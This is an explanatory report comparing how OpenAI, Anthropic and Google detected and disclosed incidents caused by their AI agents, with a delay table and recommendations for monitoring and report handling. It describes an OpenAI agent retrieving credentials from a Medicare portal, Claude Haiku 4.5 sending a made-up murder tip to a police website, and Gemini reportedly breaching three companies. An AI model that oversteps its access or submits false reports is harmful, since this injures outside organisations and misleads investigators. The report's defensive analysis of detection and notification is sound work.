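OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first has some merit, since a wrong report wastes the recipient's time, but the extra weeks didn't settle whether the model had accessed credentials. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that it had, while the company's later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. On 18 September, officials were still telling their minister that there was no such evidence, and a victim who believes that has less reason to replace its passwords. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the response, and Kwon told the hearing that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

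It then took almost 36 hours for anyone at Services Australia to see the email, because staff checked that public inbox once a day. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the site offline on 15 September. Those five days were separate from OpenAI's two delays, and checking the inbox more often would have shortened them.

In a comparable case, Anthropic's main problem was detecting what its model had done. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic explained in a report that the model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms (quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times'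 *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

| Incident | Action | Developer found it | Victim told | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

The totals are similar, at 84 and 81 days, but the remedies differ. A rule that flagged form submissions to outside websites might have found the false tip the same day. OpenAI needed a rule like that too, along with the right people to call and a deadline for telling victims. The police website's filter had marked the tip as spam, which kept it from investigators without revealing what it was.

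The evidence for Google is thinner. In the TechRadar opinion article, Mitiga's chief operating officer writes that it took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. "Confirm" could mean finding the breach, checking it or admitting it, so the figure doesn't belong in either column.

These delays probably understate the problem because they exclude incidents that nobody has found. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and its review was still running in October.

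The example firm could receive such a message, so it should have an address for security reports that somebody reads several times a day, and a quick way to check a claim. Services Australia's inbox also attracted hoaxes, so a genuine warning can look like another hoax. The firm could ask the sender for the exact times of the agent's requests, which an analyst could compare with the firm's logs within minutes if it still has them.
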